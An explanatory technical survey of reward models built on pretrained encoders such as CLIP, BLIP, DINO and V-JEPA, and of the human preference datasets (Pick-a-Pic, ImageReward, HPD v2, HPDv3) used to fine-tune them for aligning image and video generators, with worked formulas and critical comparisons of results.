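# Reward models built from pretrained vision and language encoders for aligning generative models

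## What a reward model does and what a pretrained encoder brings to it

A reward model scores a generated image, video or passage of text, and the score is meant to track how good it is. Developers use these scores to improve the generator, the model that produces the outputs. They can have the generator make several candidates and keep the one that scores highest, or they can train the generator further to raise its scores. Many reward models start from an encoder, a network that turns an image, video or text into vectors (lists of numbers that other computations can use). Encoders such as CLIP and BERT have already been through pretraining, a long stage of training on large collections of images, video or text, mostly for other uses. What the encoder learned during pretraining, and what information it discarded, affects any reward later built on it.

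### Why imitation is not enough

Developers first train a generator to imitate a very large collection of images or videos, mostly from the web. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting videos look like typical online content, with dull colours, poor camera angles and a loose match to the prompt. The paper attributes this to the mixed quality of web data, because a model that fits all of it reproduces the mediocre parts too. It introduces VADER, a method for training video generators against reward models.

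One remedy is to collect a smaller set of excellent videos and continue training on those. This is expensive for video, and each new goal requires a new set. Judgments are much easier to collect, because a person only has to rate or compare what the generator has already made. Reward models turn such judgments, or some other measure of quality, into a signal that a computer can apply millions of times. Developers of generators now rely on training with this signal. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a technical report on a family of image and video generators, describes reinforcement learning as crucial to realism, aesthetic appeal and prompt following.

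### How a diffusion model generates

Most of the image and video generators in this literature are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, one takes a clean image or video $x$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$, and it predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

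$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

No term here refers to quality. A badly framed clip of a dog counts for as much as a well-framed one.

To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and walks backwards, one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise in $x_t$, and $k_t$ sets how much of it the sampler subtracts. The number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise training adds at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to $t$. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

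Later training methods depend on a few features of this loop. A reward model normally scores the finished output $x_0$, but the generator's weights act at every step, and a standard model needs more than 25 steps for satisfactory results, according to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*. A training method therefore has to connect one score at the end with a long chain of network calls. There is also a shortcut. Rearranging the first equation, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives a rough estimate of the finished output from any intermediate step:

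$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A reward model can score that estimate before generation is complete, though early estimates are crude.

Most current systems run the loop on a compressed version of the image or video (latent diffusion), and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. A reward model that takes pixels as input needs the decoder to run first, which uses extra memory, so Prabhudesai and colleagues decode only a random subset of frames. Many recent generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. It mixes data and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict the direction from data to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$. The sampler still starts from noise and takes many steps.

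### What each encoder learns in pretraining

During pretraining, an encoder learns a task whose answers are already in the data. Its vectors tend to keep information that helps with that task and may lose the rest.

CLIP matches images to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. The two encoders work separately and produce vectors of the same length, which one can compare by cosine similarity:

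$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of their lengths. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but the model learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of picking out the right caption as a whole.

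CLIP can often match pictures to captions during training without using word order. If only one picture in the batch shows a horse on grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find its caption. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of captions in two standard image-search datasets and found that most models lost very little accuracy. They then had models choose between a correct caption and the same caption with its parts swapped. Guessing would score 50%, and CLIP scored 62% when the swap moved attributes between objects, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) adds negation and counting to the weaknesses identified in earlier work. CLIP is therefore good at registering which things, styles and settings are present, but poor at registering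 how they relate.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that this weakness appears when CLIP matches an image to a text, but not within the image or text vectors alone. If that is right, a small network trained on the image vector could recover information that the raw cosine score misses. *DRM* (2026) argues that CLIP-style encoders also compress images into representations that emphasize meaning and are less sensitive to whether objects are correctly formed. The paper uses this argument to motivate its own rival design, but the argument fits CLIP's training task of matching images to captions, which rarely mention errors such as a sixth finger. CLIP's text encoder also reads only the first 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything later in a prompt cannot affect the score.

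*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps CLIP's matching loss and adds a second mode in which every block of the text encoder has a cross-attention layer, where each word's vector takes in information from the image patches. A small output layer then classifies the pair as matched or unmatched. Training favours hard negatives, which are wrong captions that resemble the right one, and a third loss trains the model to write captions. These changes make BLIP more sensitive to which attribute belongs to which object, and it scored 88% on the attribute test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. It remained weak on relations, scoring 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs. In one example, it gave 81% probability to a caption that had the grass eating the horse.

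BERT works on text alone. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. The vectors therefore carry a good deal of information about topic, grammar and the sense of a word in its context. Truth and helpfulness affect the loss only so far as they help predict a missing word, and a fluent falsehood may be as easy to fill in as a fact. Word order also matters less than one might expect, according to earlier experiments with shuffled text cited in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*. The most important caveat for building a reward model on BERT is in a footnote to the original paper, which warns that the single vector summarizing the whole input is not a meaningful representation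 of a sentence without fine-tuning.

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) cuts a clip into small cubes, hides 90 to 95% of them and trains a network to reconstruct the hidden pixels, with squared error as the loss. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network could simply copy a hidden patch from the frame before. VideoMAE prevents this by hiding the same positions in every frame. After fine-tuning on labelled actions, accuracy on a motion-recognition dataset was 69.6% with this mask and 61.5% with a mask that hid whole frames. The pixel loss makes the encoder sensitive to appearance and local movement, including texture and lighting that may have no bearing on what happens in the clip, but it doesn't teach the encoder the names of actions.

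V-JEPA hides parts of a video too, but it predicts vectors where VideoMAE predicts pixels. In the version of Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, an encoder $E$ processes the visible part $x$, and a predictor $P$ estimates the vectors of the hidden part $y$, given its position $\Delta_y$:

$$\|P(E(x), \Delta_y) - \bar{E}(y)\|_1$$

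The target encoder $\bar{E}$ is a slow-moving average of $E$, and no gradient passes through it. Without these precautions, the network could reach a perfect score by giving every video the same vector. Because the targets are learned, the encoder can leave out unpredictable detail. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method to more than a million hours of video. According to the paper, the approach keeps the path of a moving object, for example, but ignores the exact position of each blade of grass.

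Bardes and colleagues also compared pixel and feature targets directly, training otherwise identical networks on the same videos. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on top. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, the pixel-trained encoder reached 68.6% and the feature-trained one 73.7%. The gap was only 0.2 points on a dataset whose labels depend on motion, and fine-tuning the whole network narrowed the Kinetics gap to 0.2 points as well. Pixel prediction seems to leave useful information in a form that is harder to use without fine-tuning.

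V-JEPA's prediction error can serve as a surprise score, which measures how far a video departs from what the encoder predicts for its hidden or future parts. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this score to pick the physically impossible video out of a pair, with 98%, 66% and 62% accuracy on three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor, did barely better than untrained networks. V-JEPA detected vanishing objects well, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on colour changes, collisions or objects passing through one another. Even its successes may be fragile, because *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found very similar frame-by-frame surprise curves for possible and impossible videos, which makes judgments based on average surprise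 highly sensitive to noise.

DINO learns from images with no captions or labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, made several altered copies of each image and trained a student network to give the same output as a teacher network that received a different copy. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The alterations were crops, colour shifts, blur and solarization (inverting the bright tones), so the training pushes the encoder to disregard those differences. The encoder still captures object identity, object boundaries and scene layout well. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the approach to 7 billion parameters and improved the vectors for individual patches. DINOv3 still loses some colour and fine detail. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt images from its frozen vectors,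 both suffered, and they had to add a second encoder to supply them. DINO would therefore be a poor choice for a reward for colour or sharpness. The original DINO also has no text encoder, so it cannot score how well an image matches a prompt.

### Two routes from encoder to reward

Prabhudesai and colleagues describe two ways to turn such a model into a reward. In frozen use, developers leave the encoder's weights unchanged. The score may come directly from the encoder. For example, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) still includes the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for prompt and image among its rewards. The score may also come from a reward head, a small trained layer or network that maps the vectors to a score. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a head on CLIP image vectors, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10.

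Preference fine-tuning changes the encoder itself by continuing its training on human choices between outputs for the same prompt. A pairwise loss pushes the preferred output's score above the rejected one's. HPS v2 and PickScore were both fine-tuned from CLIP, HPS v2 on 798,090 choices and PickScore on 584,000. The VADER paper refers to "small amounts" of preference data. These datasets are small compared with CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, but they are still expensive to annotate. Fine-tuning can move the scores closer to human taste, but *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) argues that CLIP-based reward models are still limited by what the pretrained CLIP can represent.

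Some cases fall between using a pretrained encoder frozen and fine-tuning it on human preferences. For actions, Prabhudesai and colleagues' VADER used a VideoMAE classifier that had already been fine-tuned on action labels, and took its predicted probability of the desired action as the reward. This is closer to frozen use, because the fine-tuning involved no human preferences and VADER left the classifier unchanged.

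The table lists typical choices, most of them from VADER. The entry for physical plausibility is from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The entry for written text follows from Devlin and colleagues' warning about BERT's summary vector.

| Quality wanted | Encoder or model | Route | Where the score comes from |
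|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | CLIP | Frozen, or fine-tuned on preferences (HPS v2, PickScore) | Similarity of prompt and image, or predicted human preference |
| Aesthetics | CLIP | Frozen, with a reward head | Predicted human rating |
| Object removal | YOLOS, an object detector | Frozen | One minus the detector's confidence that the object is present |
| A given action | VideoMAE, already fine-tuned on action labels | Frozen | Probability of that action |
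| Consistency over time | V-JEPA | Frozen | Negative of the masked-prediction loss |
| Physical plausibility | V-JEPA 2 | Frozen | Agreement between predicted and actual vectors of future frames |
| Quality of written text | BERT | Fine-tuned, with a reward head | Predicted human judgment |

Encoders of this kind are no longer the default for new image generators. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its generator with four rewards, for prompt match, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness, and each comes from a vision-language model (VLM). A VLM is a language model that also takes images or video as input and can answer questions about them. *DRM* points out that these VLMs still use a CLIP-style encoder to take in the image, so they can inherit its weakness on structure and detail. VLM rewards are also slow to run, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* notes that those that write out their verdict as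 text often make it impractical to pass a reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the output, back to the generator.

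## Taking a reward from an image encoder without preference fine-tuning

Frozen image encoders produce scores quickly, and most of these need no human judgments of quality. Developers can use them to measure how well an image matches its prompt, whether it contains a certain object, or how closely it resembles a target picture. Aesthetic appeal is harder to measure because captions and object labels carry little information about it, so developers usually train a reward head on human ratings for that purpose.

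### Similarity to the prompt

The simplest reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, rescaled it as follows, with $u$ for the text vector and $v$ for the image vector:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(u, v),\, 0)$$

The score was designed to grade captions for photographs. To use it as a reward for an image generator, one holds the text fixed and varies the image. A single consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

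The factor of 2.5 compensates for the narrow range of the raw cosines. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. If a generator makes two images for the same prompt, with cosines of 0.212 and 0.202, their CLIPScores are 0.530 and 0.505. The image vectors are at angles of 77.8 and 78.3 degrees to the prompt's vector, which is nearly perpendicular, even if both images match the prompt well.

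Whether such a small gap matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, depends only on the order, so it keeps the first image. If the developer adds the cosine to an aesthetic score that runs from 1 to 10, a gap of 0.01 has almost no effect unless CLIP gets a very large weight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, can magnify the gap because it subtracts the average score of a group of outputs and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.207 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the two scores become +1 and −1. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 would also become +1 and −1, so a trivial difference can affect training as much as a large one.

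CLIP similarity is best at catching plain mismatches. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions for which people had picked the better one. When one caption was wrong for the image, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time. When both were correct and written by people, agreement fell to 56.5%, not far above chance, though no metric in the comparison exceeded 65.4% on these pairs. CLIP may therefore be unreliable for ranking the outputs of a good generator, since most of them will match the prompt at least roughly.

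In another test, which used captions with a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. CLIP does far worse on spatial relations, where its results are near chance, so the score suits prompts that mainly name a subject, a style or a setting. It is a weak guide to which of two images people would like more, and versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices predict that better.

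### Confidence from an object detector

If the goal is only to remove one kind of object, a detector gives a more direct signal than CLIP. Prabhudesai and colleagues used this reward:

$$R(x) = 1 - p_k(x)$$

An object detector can supply a reward through $p_k(x)$, its confidence that image $x$ contains an object of category $k$. Researchers used YOLOS, a detector trained on 118,000 annotated images, to train a video generator to stop showing books. The reward for a frame is $1 - p_k(x)$, so a frame with a book confidence of 0.90 earns 0.10. To add an object, one can use $p_k(x)$ itself as the reward. The annotations record which objects are in an image, so nobody has to judge the image's quality.

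In the published examples, a blanket or some bread replaced the books. The paper shows only sample frames and gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how reliable the method was. The reward also depends on almost nothing in the frame except whether the detector finds a book. A book too distorted to recognize therefore earns the same reward as a missing one, and a bizarre replacement earns the same as a sensible one. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so the generator gets a higher reward for leaving out a book even when the user asks for a book beside a cup. The method works only for categories that the detector has learned.

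### Similarity to a reference image

Some tasks come with a picture of the right answer. A model may have to reproduce a chart, a web page or a drawing by writing code that draws it again. The developer can then run the code and compare the resulting picture with the target:

$$R(x, y) = \cos(f(x), f(y))$$

In this formula $x$ is the rendered picture, $y$ is the target and $f$ is a frozen encoder. The reward uses the target instead of the prompt. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) point out in *IR4RL* that one advantage over imitating reference code is that a program can differ from the reference and still draw the right picture. A drawback is that a single score at the end gives equal credit to every line of the program, good or bad. *IR4RL* reduces this problem by also rendering unfinished programs and rewarding each new piece of code for how much it changes the similarity to the target.

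The choice of $f$ determines which errors lower the reward. With raw pixels, a small shift in the margins can heavily penalize a chart that is otherwise correct. CLIP vectors are less sensitive to the shift, but also to real mistakes. In *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found CLIP similarities of 0.91 and 0.94 for outputs with serious errors: a chart with wrong axis labels and shifted data points, and a web page with wrong prices and product names. (Similarities between two images run much higher than those between an image and a text, so these values are not comparable with 0.212.) To address this, they had a small language model extract colours, labels and axis limits from the code, and added a reward for each one that matched the target's.

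DINO is a natural alternative because it learns from images alone, so its vectors don't depend on what people mention in captions. According to *ViCo* (2026), an earlier system called VinciCoder used DINOv2 similarity as a reward for writing code. Exact geometry may still need a separate reward term. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) compared several rewards, including DreamSim, a learned measure of how alike two images look. Training on DreamSim alone levelled off early and left a pixel error of 4.90, against 4.50 for a reward that compared pixels and edges, though it scored slightly higher on DINO similarity (95.90 against 95.65). The differences are small but fit the idea that feature-based rewards favour overall appearance over exact placement.

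#### CodingDINO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding DINO*, applied a DINO reward to a much wider range of tasks. Their system, CodingDINO, is a language model with 27 billion parameters that turns images and videos into programs for web pages, vector drawings, 3D scenes and animations. It writes a program, looks at the rendered result and revises the code, with up to six renders per task during training. If the final program fails to run or render, the reward is zero. Otherwise it depends on the type of program:

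$$R_{\text{2D}} = \frac{a_2 + a_3}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{3D}} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + d}{3}$$

The reward formula uses no human ratings. Its terms $a_2$ and $a_3$ are cosine similarities between the target and the render, computed from the single summary vector that frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 each produce for a whole frame. For the term $d$, a separate frozen network estimates how far away each part of the picture is, and $d$ falls as the two depth maps diverge. For a video, the reward is the average over frames at matching times.

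The team first trained the model on working programs written by a stronger model, then used GRPO with eight attempts per target. During the GRPO stage, the share of programs that ran rose from 47% to 98% on a video benchmark, and the score for matching the target's appearance rose from 0.666 to 0.837. The zero reward for broken programs probably explains much of the increase in programs that ran. The finished system ranked first on 10 of 12 main measures, although GPT-6 Astra scored higher on matching the appearance of 3D objects (0.941 against 0.887).

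Yu and colleagues repeated the GRPO stage from the same starting model with four different rewards to find out which parts of the reward mattered. The table shows selected results. The last column measures how closely the HTML tag structure of a generated page matches the original's.

| Reward | Pixel error, web pages (lower is better) | Perceptual error, vector drawings (lower is better) | Edge accuracy, diagrams (higher is better) | Tag structure, web pages (higher is better) |
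|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.1 | 0.210 | 0.345 | 0.453 |
| DINOv3 | 36.2 | 0.214 | 0.343 | 0.455 |
| Both | 32.3 | 0.213 | 0.360 | 0.433 |
| Both, with depth | 24.2 | 0.162 | 0.394 | 0.354 |

Swapping DINOv2 for DINOv3 changed little. Adding depth improved all three visual measures, none of which uses DINO, so the gain isn't just a higher score on the training reward. Tag structure got worse, which is unsurprising because the reward measures only the picture, not how the code is organized. Yu and colleagues suggest that depth helps separate overlapping layers and moving objects, which a single DINO vector for the whole frame blends together.

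That explanation may be right, but it doesn't fit all of the results. The paper uses depth in the reward only for 3D programs, yet web pages and vector drawings improved a great deal. Skills learned on 3D scenes may have carried over, or some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The model trained with depth also wrote about 72,000 tokens per task on the video benchmark, compared with 19,000 to 25,000 for the models trained with a single DINO encoder. Some of its advantage there may come from the extra tokens.

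### Agreement with DINO inside the generator

DINO vectors can also shape a generator's internal computations. An earlier method called REPA adds a loss to the training of a diffusion model, which pulls the model's intermediate vectors toward DINOv2's vectors for the same image. Mo and Yun (2026), in *Improving Visual Representation Alignment Generation with GRPO*, turned this loss into a reward. In their method, VRPO, one takes a real training image $x_0$, adds noise, runs the generator on the noisy version and reads out an intermediate vector $h_t$. The reward is its agreement with the frozen DINOv2 vector of the clean image:

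$$R_{\text{semantic}} = \cos(h_t, f(x_0))$$

A small linear layer first converts $h_t$ to the right length. VRPO combines this reward with one for realism and one for smooth changes in $h_t$ from step to step. The best weights in the paper's tests were 0.5 for agreement with DINOv2, 0.3 for realism and 0.2 for smoothness.

REPA's loss is exactly one minus this cosine, so both methods get the same information from DINOv2. They differ in VRPO's two extra rewards and in how it adjusts the strength of the signal during training. Mo and Yun tested both methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images depart from those of real ones. Lower is better. REPA reached 5.93 after 400,000 training steps, and VRPO reached 4.12 after 170,000. VRPO's FID rose to 5.91 without the DINOv2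 reward, but only to 4.62 without the realism reward and 4.38 without the smoothness reward.

Reported agreement with DINOv2 also rose from 0.70 to 0.76, but this is weaker evidence than the FID result because VRPO trains directly for that agreement.

VRPO is useful for training a generator but not for choosing among its outputs, because a newly generated picture has no clean original to compare with. The reward also doesn't depend on the prompt or class label. Mo and Yun warn that the reward may work poorly on images unlike DINOv2's training data, such as medical scans.

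### A head trained on human ratings

Unlike the scores above, the LAION aesthetic predictor needs human ratings. It is a linear function of CLIP's image vector $v(x)$:

$$s(x) = w \cdot v(x) + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s(x)$ predicts those ratings. Because the function is linear, a given change in the CLIP vector changes the score by the same amount whether the image is a portrait or a diagram. Schuhmann (2022) also tried more flexible heads in *LAION-Aesthetics*. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear head because its ranking of web images looked best.

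Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the training data as 176,000 ratings, but Schuhmann's announcement lists those as one of three sources. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced all three and counted 428,632 images. About 60% are photographs from an online competition site, 34% are AI-generated images and 6% are logos. The 176,000 ratings are for the AI-generated images and came from 294 enthusiasts, with the 50 most active giving 87.4% of them. The logos were rated by 18 people.

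The photographs have many more ratings, about 210 each, but competition voters judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. A head trained on the average marks may therefore treat a grim subject as a sign of poor quality.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high quality. They were mostly oil paintings, Japanese woodblock prints, watercolours and photographs, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, made up mainly of modern Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, reached 6.5. Only one of 762 Picassos did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. The researchers didn't have people rate the same works,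 so the audit can't show how far the predictor's scores differ from popular taste. But the predictor strongly favoured realistic landscapes, city scenes and portraits, and a generator trained on this reward will probably drift toward them.

Training raised the average score of Prabhudesai and colleagues' video generator from 4.61 to 7.31 on training prompts, and from 4.49 to 7.12 on new prompts. In the museum audit, only two of nearly a quarter of a million images scored 7 or more. The average generated video is unlikely to be more beautiful than almost everything in the Met, so a good part of the increase probably reflects the predictor's biases. The paper's human comparison doesn't settle this because it covered a different reward.

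The predictor also ignores the prompt, so a lovely mountain scene gets a high score even if the user asked for a bicycle. For some of their videos, Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore combined the predictor with HPS v2.1, a reward that takes the prompt into account.

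## Fine-tuning an image-text encoder on human choices

In 2023 three teams fine-tuned CLIP or BLIP on people's choices between images for the same prompt. The resulting reward models, PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, remain in wide use. Their training losses are nearly the same, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the data.

### Where the choices come from

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted images for their own use. Users of a web app typed a prompt, received two images, and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The version used to train PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. A later release has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

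These users know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, which a hired annotator has to guess. But they also decide what the dataset contains. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples. Some NSFW content (sexual or violent material) also got through, although Kirstain and colleagues banned users who generated it and filtered out prompts with certain phrases. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training a generator on PickScore gave more NSFW images than training on HPS v2, even for harmless prompts, and attributes this to the prompts in Pick-a-Pic. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) repeats the warning. The prompts are a plausible explanation, though the two reward models also learned from different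 annotators and images. *Human Preference Score* (2023), the forerunner of HPS v2, used choices from a Discord server, and its dataset also contains some NSFW images that the moderators missed.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional company and trained them. The team took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million user prompts and the images Stable Diffusion made from them. To vary the sample, they converted prompts into vectors and used an algorithm to pick ones that differed from those already chosen. Each prompt came with four to nine images. Annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether objects look right) and its harmlessness, then ranked the whole set. After two months, the team had 136,892 pairs of compared images from 8,878 prompts.

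Written instructions make labels more uniform, but they also build the developers' priorities into the data. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than how well an image matches the prompt. An image that leaves out a requested object can therefore rank above a complete one with a deformed hand. Malformed bodies had a frequency of about 21% across prompt categories, so the training data included many examples of this fault. Because the images came from Stable Diffusion, the data had no examples of faults that only other generators produce.

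For HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPS v2, Wu and colleagues tried to remove two of these biases. The first was in the prompts. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site. Some combine conflicting styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. The team used ChatGPT to rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence without most of the style words. This made the prompts easier to judge and reduced NSFW content, but it may also have left HPS v2 with fewer training examples for judging whether an image follows a requested style.

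The second bias was in the images, which in earlier datasets came mostly from Stable Diffusion and its variants. HPD v2 draws on nine generators and on real photographs, but five of the generators appear only in the test set. For training, one annotator ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images, which gives six pairs per group and 645,090 choices in total. The other 153,000 choices form the test set, where ten people ranked each group. Only 57 people worked on the whole dataset, and their instructions also put looks first. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean image of a cat with elf ears ranks above a blurry, badly formed one.

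In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) aimed for more reliable labels and newer images. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million pairs. For most of these, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the team kept a pair for training only if its confidence level was above 95%. The rest are choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves. HPDv3 also includes 57,759 photographs from the web, which the team selected with an aesthetic predictor. They retrained the predictor because the public version strongly preferred oil paintings. The museum audit of the LAION predictor later found a similar preference.

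Mean agreement among annotators was 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. More careful annotation accounts for only part of this difference, because agreement also depends on how different the images are. Within HPD v2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 62.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. HPDv3 includes easy choices because it compares good photographs and images from recent generators with images from some very old ones. The 59.9% figure can't be ordinary agreement between two people, because every pair of generators in Wu and colleagues' table scored higher, so Ma and colleagues presumably used a stricter measure. Keeping only near-unanimous pairs removes careless labels, but it also removes close comparisons, which a reward model often has to make when it scores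 several outputs of one good generator.

| Dataset | Who chose | Size | Prompts | Images | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app | 583,747 training examples | Whatever users typed | Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and a variant of 1.5 | Popular prompts, NSFW content |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 136,892 pairs | DiffusionDB, selected for variety | Stable Diffusion | Fidelity above prompt match, style words |
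| HPD v2 | 57 paid annotators | 798,090 choices | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | Nine generators and photographs | Looks above prompt match, few style requests |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million pairs | Mixed, including captions of photographs | 16 generators and photographs | Few close calls |

Preference data also goes out of date as generators improve. *HPSv3++* (2026) shows cases where HPSv3, the reward model that Ma and colleagues trained, gives high scores to poor or off-topic images and low scores to good ones from newer generators. The paper adds 212,000 pairs from Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator, with separate labels for following the prompt and for aesthetics. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as they do when a reward model is used to train a generator. An automatic check discarded a human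 label when both a vision-language model and HPSv3 contradicted it, which cut the dataset from about 309,000 labels to 212,000. The check catches mistakes, but it can also discard labels where people noticed something that existing models miss.

### How the fine-tuned models compute a score

PickScore and HPS v2 keep CLIP's two encoders. The score is the cosine similarity of the prompt's vector $u(c)$ and the image's vector $v(x)$, multiplied by a number $T$:

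$$s(x, c) = T \cos(u(c), v(x))$$

$T$ is CLIP's temperature, which is learned in training. At $T = 100$, the two images from the earlier example, whose cosines are 0.212 and 0.202, score 21.2 and 20.2. HPS v2 reports scores on this scale, and the generators in its 2023 benchmark averaged between about 23 and 28.

This design needs no new parts, and a developer can compute the prompt's vector once and reuse it for every image. But the model combines the prompt and the image only at the end, when it multiplies their vectors, so it can't go back to the image to check a detail from the prompt, such as whether a cup is to the left of a bowl.

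ImageReward starts from BLIP and uses its cross-attention layers to combine the prompt with the image. A reward head then turns the combined features into one number. The head can output a number of any size, so ImageReward needs no temperature. However, the text encoder has to run again for every image.

### The pairwise loss

Annotators supply choices, and the model produces scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. All three models use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each image a positive strength, and an image's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. With strength $e^{s}$ for an image with score $s$, the probability that image 1 beats image 2 is

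$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For one pair, with $s_w$ the score of the preferred image and $s_l$ that of the rejected one, this means minimizing

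$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The loss is close to zero when the preferred image scores much higher, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model has the order wrong. In the example, the scores differ by 1.0, so the model gives the first image a probability of $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person preferred the first image and 1.31 if they preferred the second.

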